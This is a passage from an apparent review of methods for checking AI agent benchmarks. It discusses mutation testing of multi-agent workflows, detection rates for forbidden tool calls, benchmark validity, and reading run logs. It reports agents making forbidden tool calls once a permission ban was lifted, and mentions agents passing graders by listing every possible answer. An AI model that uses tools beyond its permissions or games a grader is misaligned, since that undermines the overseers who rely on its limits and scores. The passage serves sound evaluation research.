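Some damage leaves the agent's answers correct. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, also from November 2026, used 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows in which several agents share a job. In one workflow, an agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. If someone accidentally lifts that ban, a customer who asks about baggage still gets the right answer, so a benchmark of such questions gives the same score.

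In 177 of the altered workflows, tests could get an agent to make a forbidden tool call. A small test set modeled on task-success benchmarks, with one or two requests per agent, exposed the fault in 50.3% of these workflows, and a set modeled on developers' quick checks exposed it in 55.9%. Tests that asked agents to use forbidden tools exposed it in all 177, but this was guaranteed, because the study counted only the faults that those tests could expose.

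The 50.3% figure comes from a stand-in for a task-success benchmark, run with the small model GPT-4.1 mini, and real benchmarks could do better or worse. The study also searched the logs for forbidden calls, whereas a benchmark that grades only the final result could miss even the violations that its own tasks trigger.

The study's lowest detection rates, between 19% and 28%, were for deleting a ban without granting access to the tool. The tool stayed blocked, so the undetected deletions were not permission violations.

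Positive controls cover only the kinds of damage the evaluator thought to try. A benchmark that detects a missing cancellation tool may still fail to detect an agent with too many permissions.

### Reliability and validity

Defenders of the two controls can reply that neither was designed to prove a score valid. Zhu and colleagues treat validity as a separate problem with two parts. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade indicates success on the task, and *task validity* means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. They check both with a list of questions about the benchmark, such as whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer.

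The reply is correct about the purpose of the controls. A score with a constant error can still be useful, just as a scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. A team that only wants to know whether last week's change made its agent worse may not need the exact success rate.

But the errors in these benchmarks vary from agent to agent. Weak tests raised some agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified more than others', and τ²-bench gave a slightly higher score to an agent that had lost a tool. A narrow error bar can make such scores look more trustworthy than they are.

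The reply also understates what the controls can detect. Rerun results varied more on Cao's ambiguous tasks, and changing the screen exposed the replay script. Either control can therefore reveal a validity problem, although passing both doesn't rule one out.

Reading individual run records can find problems that both controls miss. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes giving two language models the transcript, rules and answer key for failed runs on airline tasks, and asking whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Reviewing failed runs can reveal a grader that is too strict. A grader that is too lenient passes runs that should fail, so evaluators also need to read some of the successful runs.
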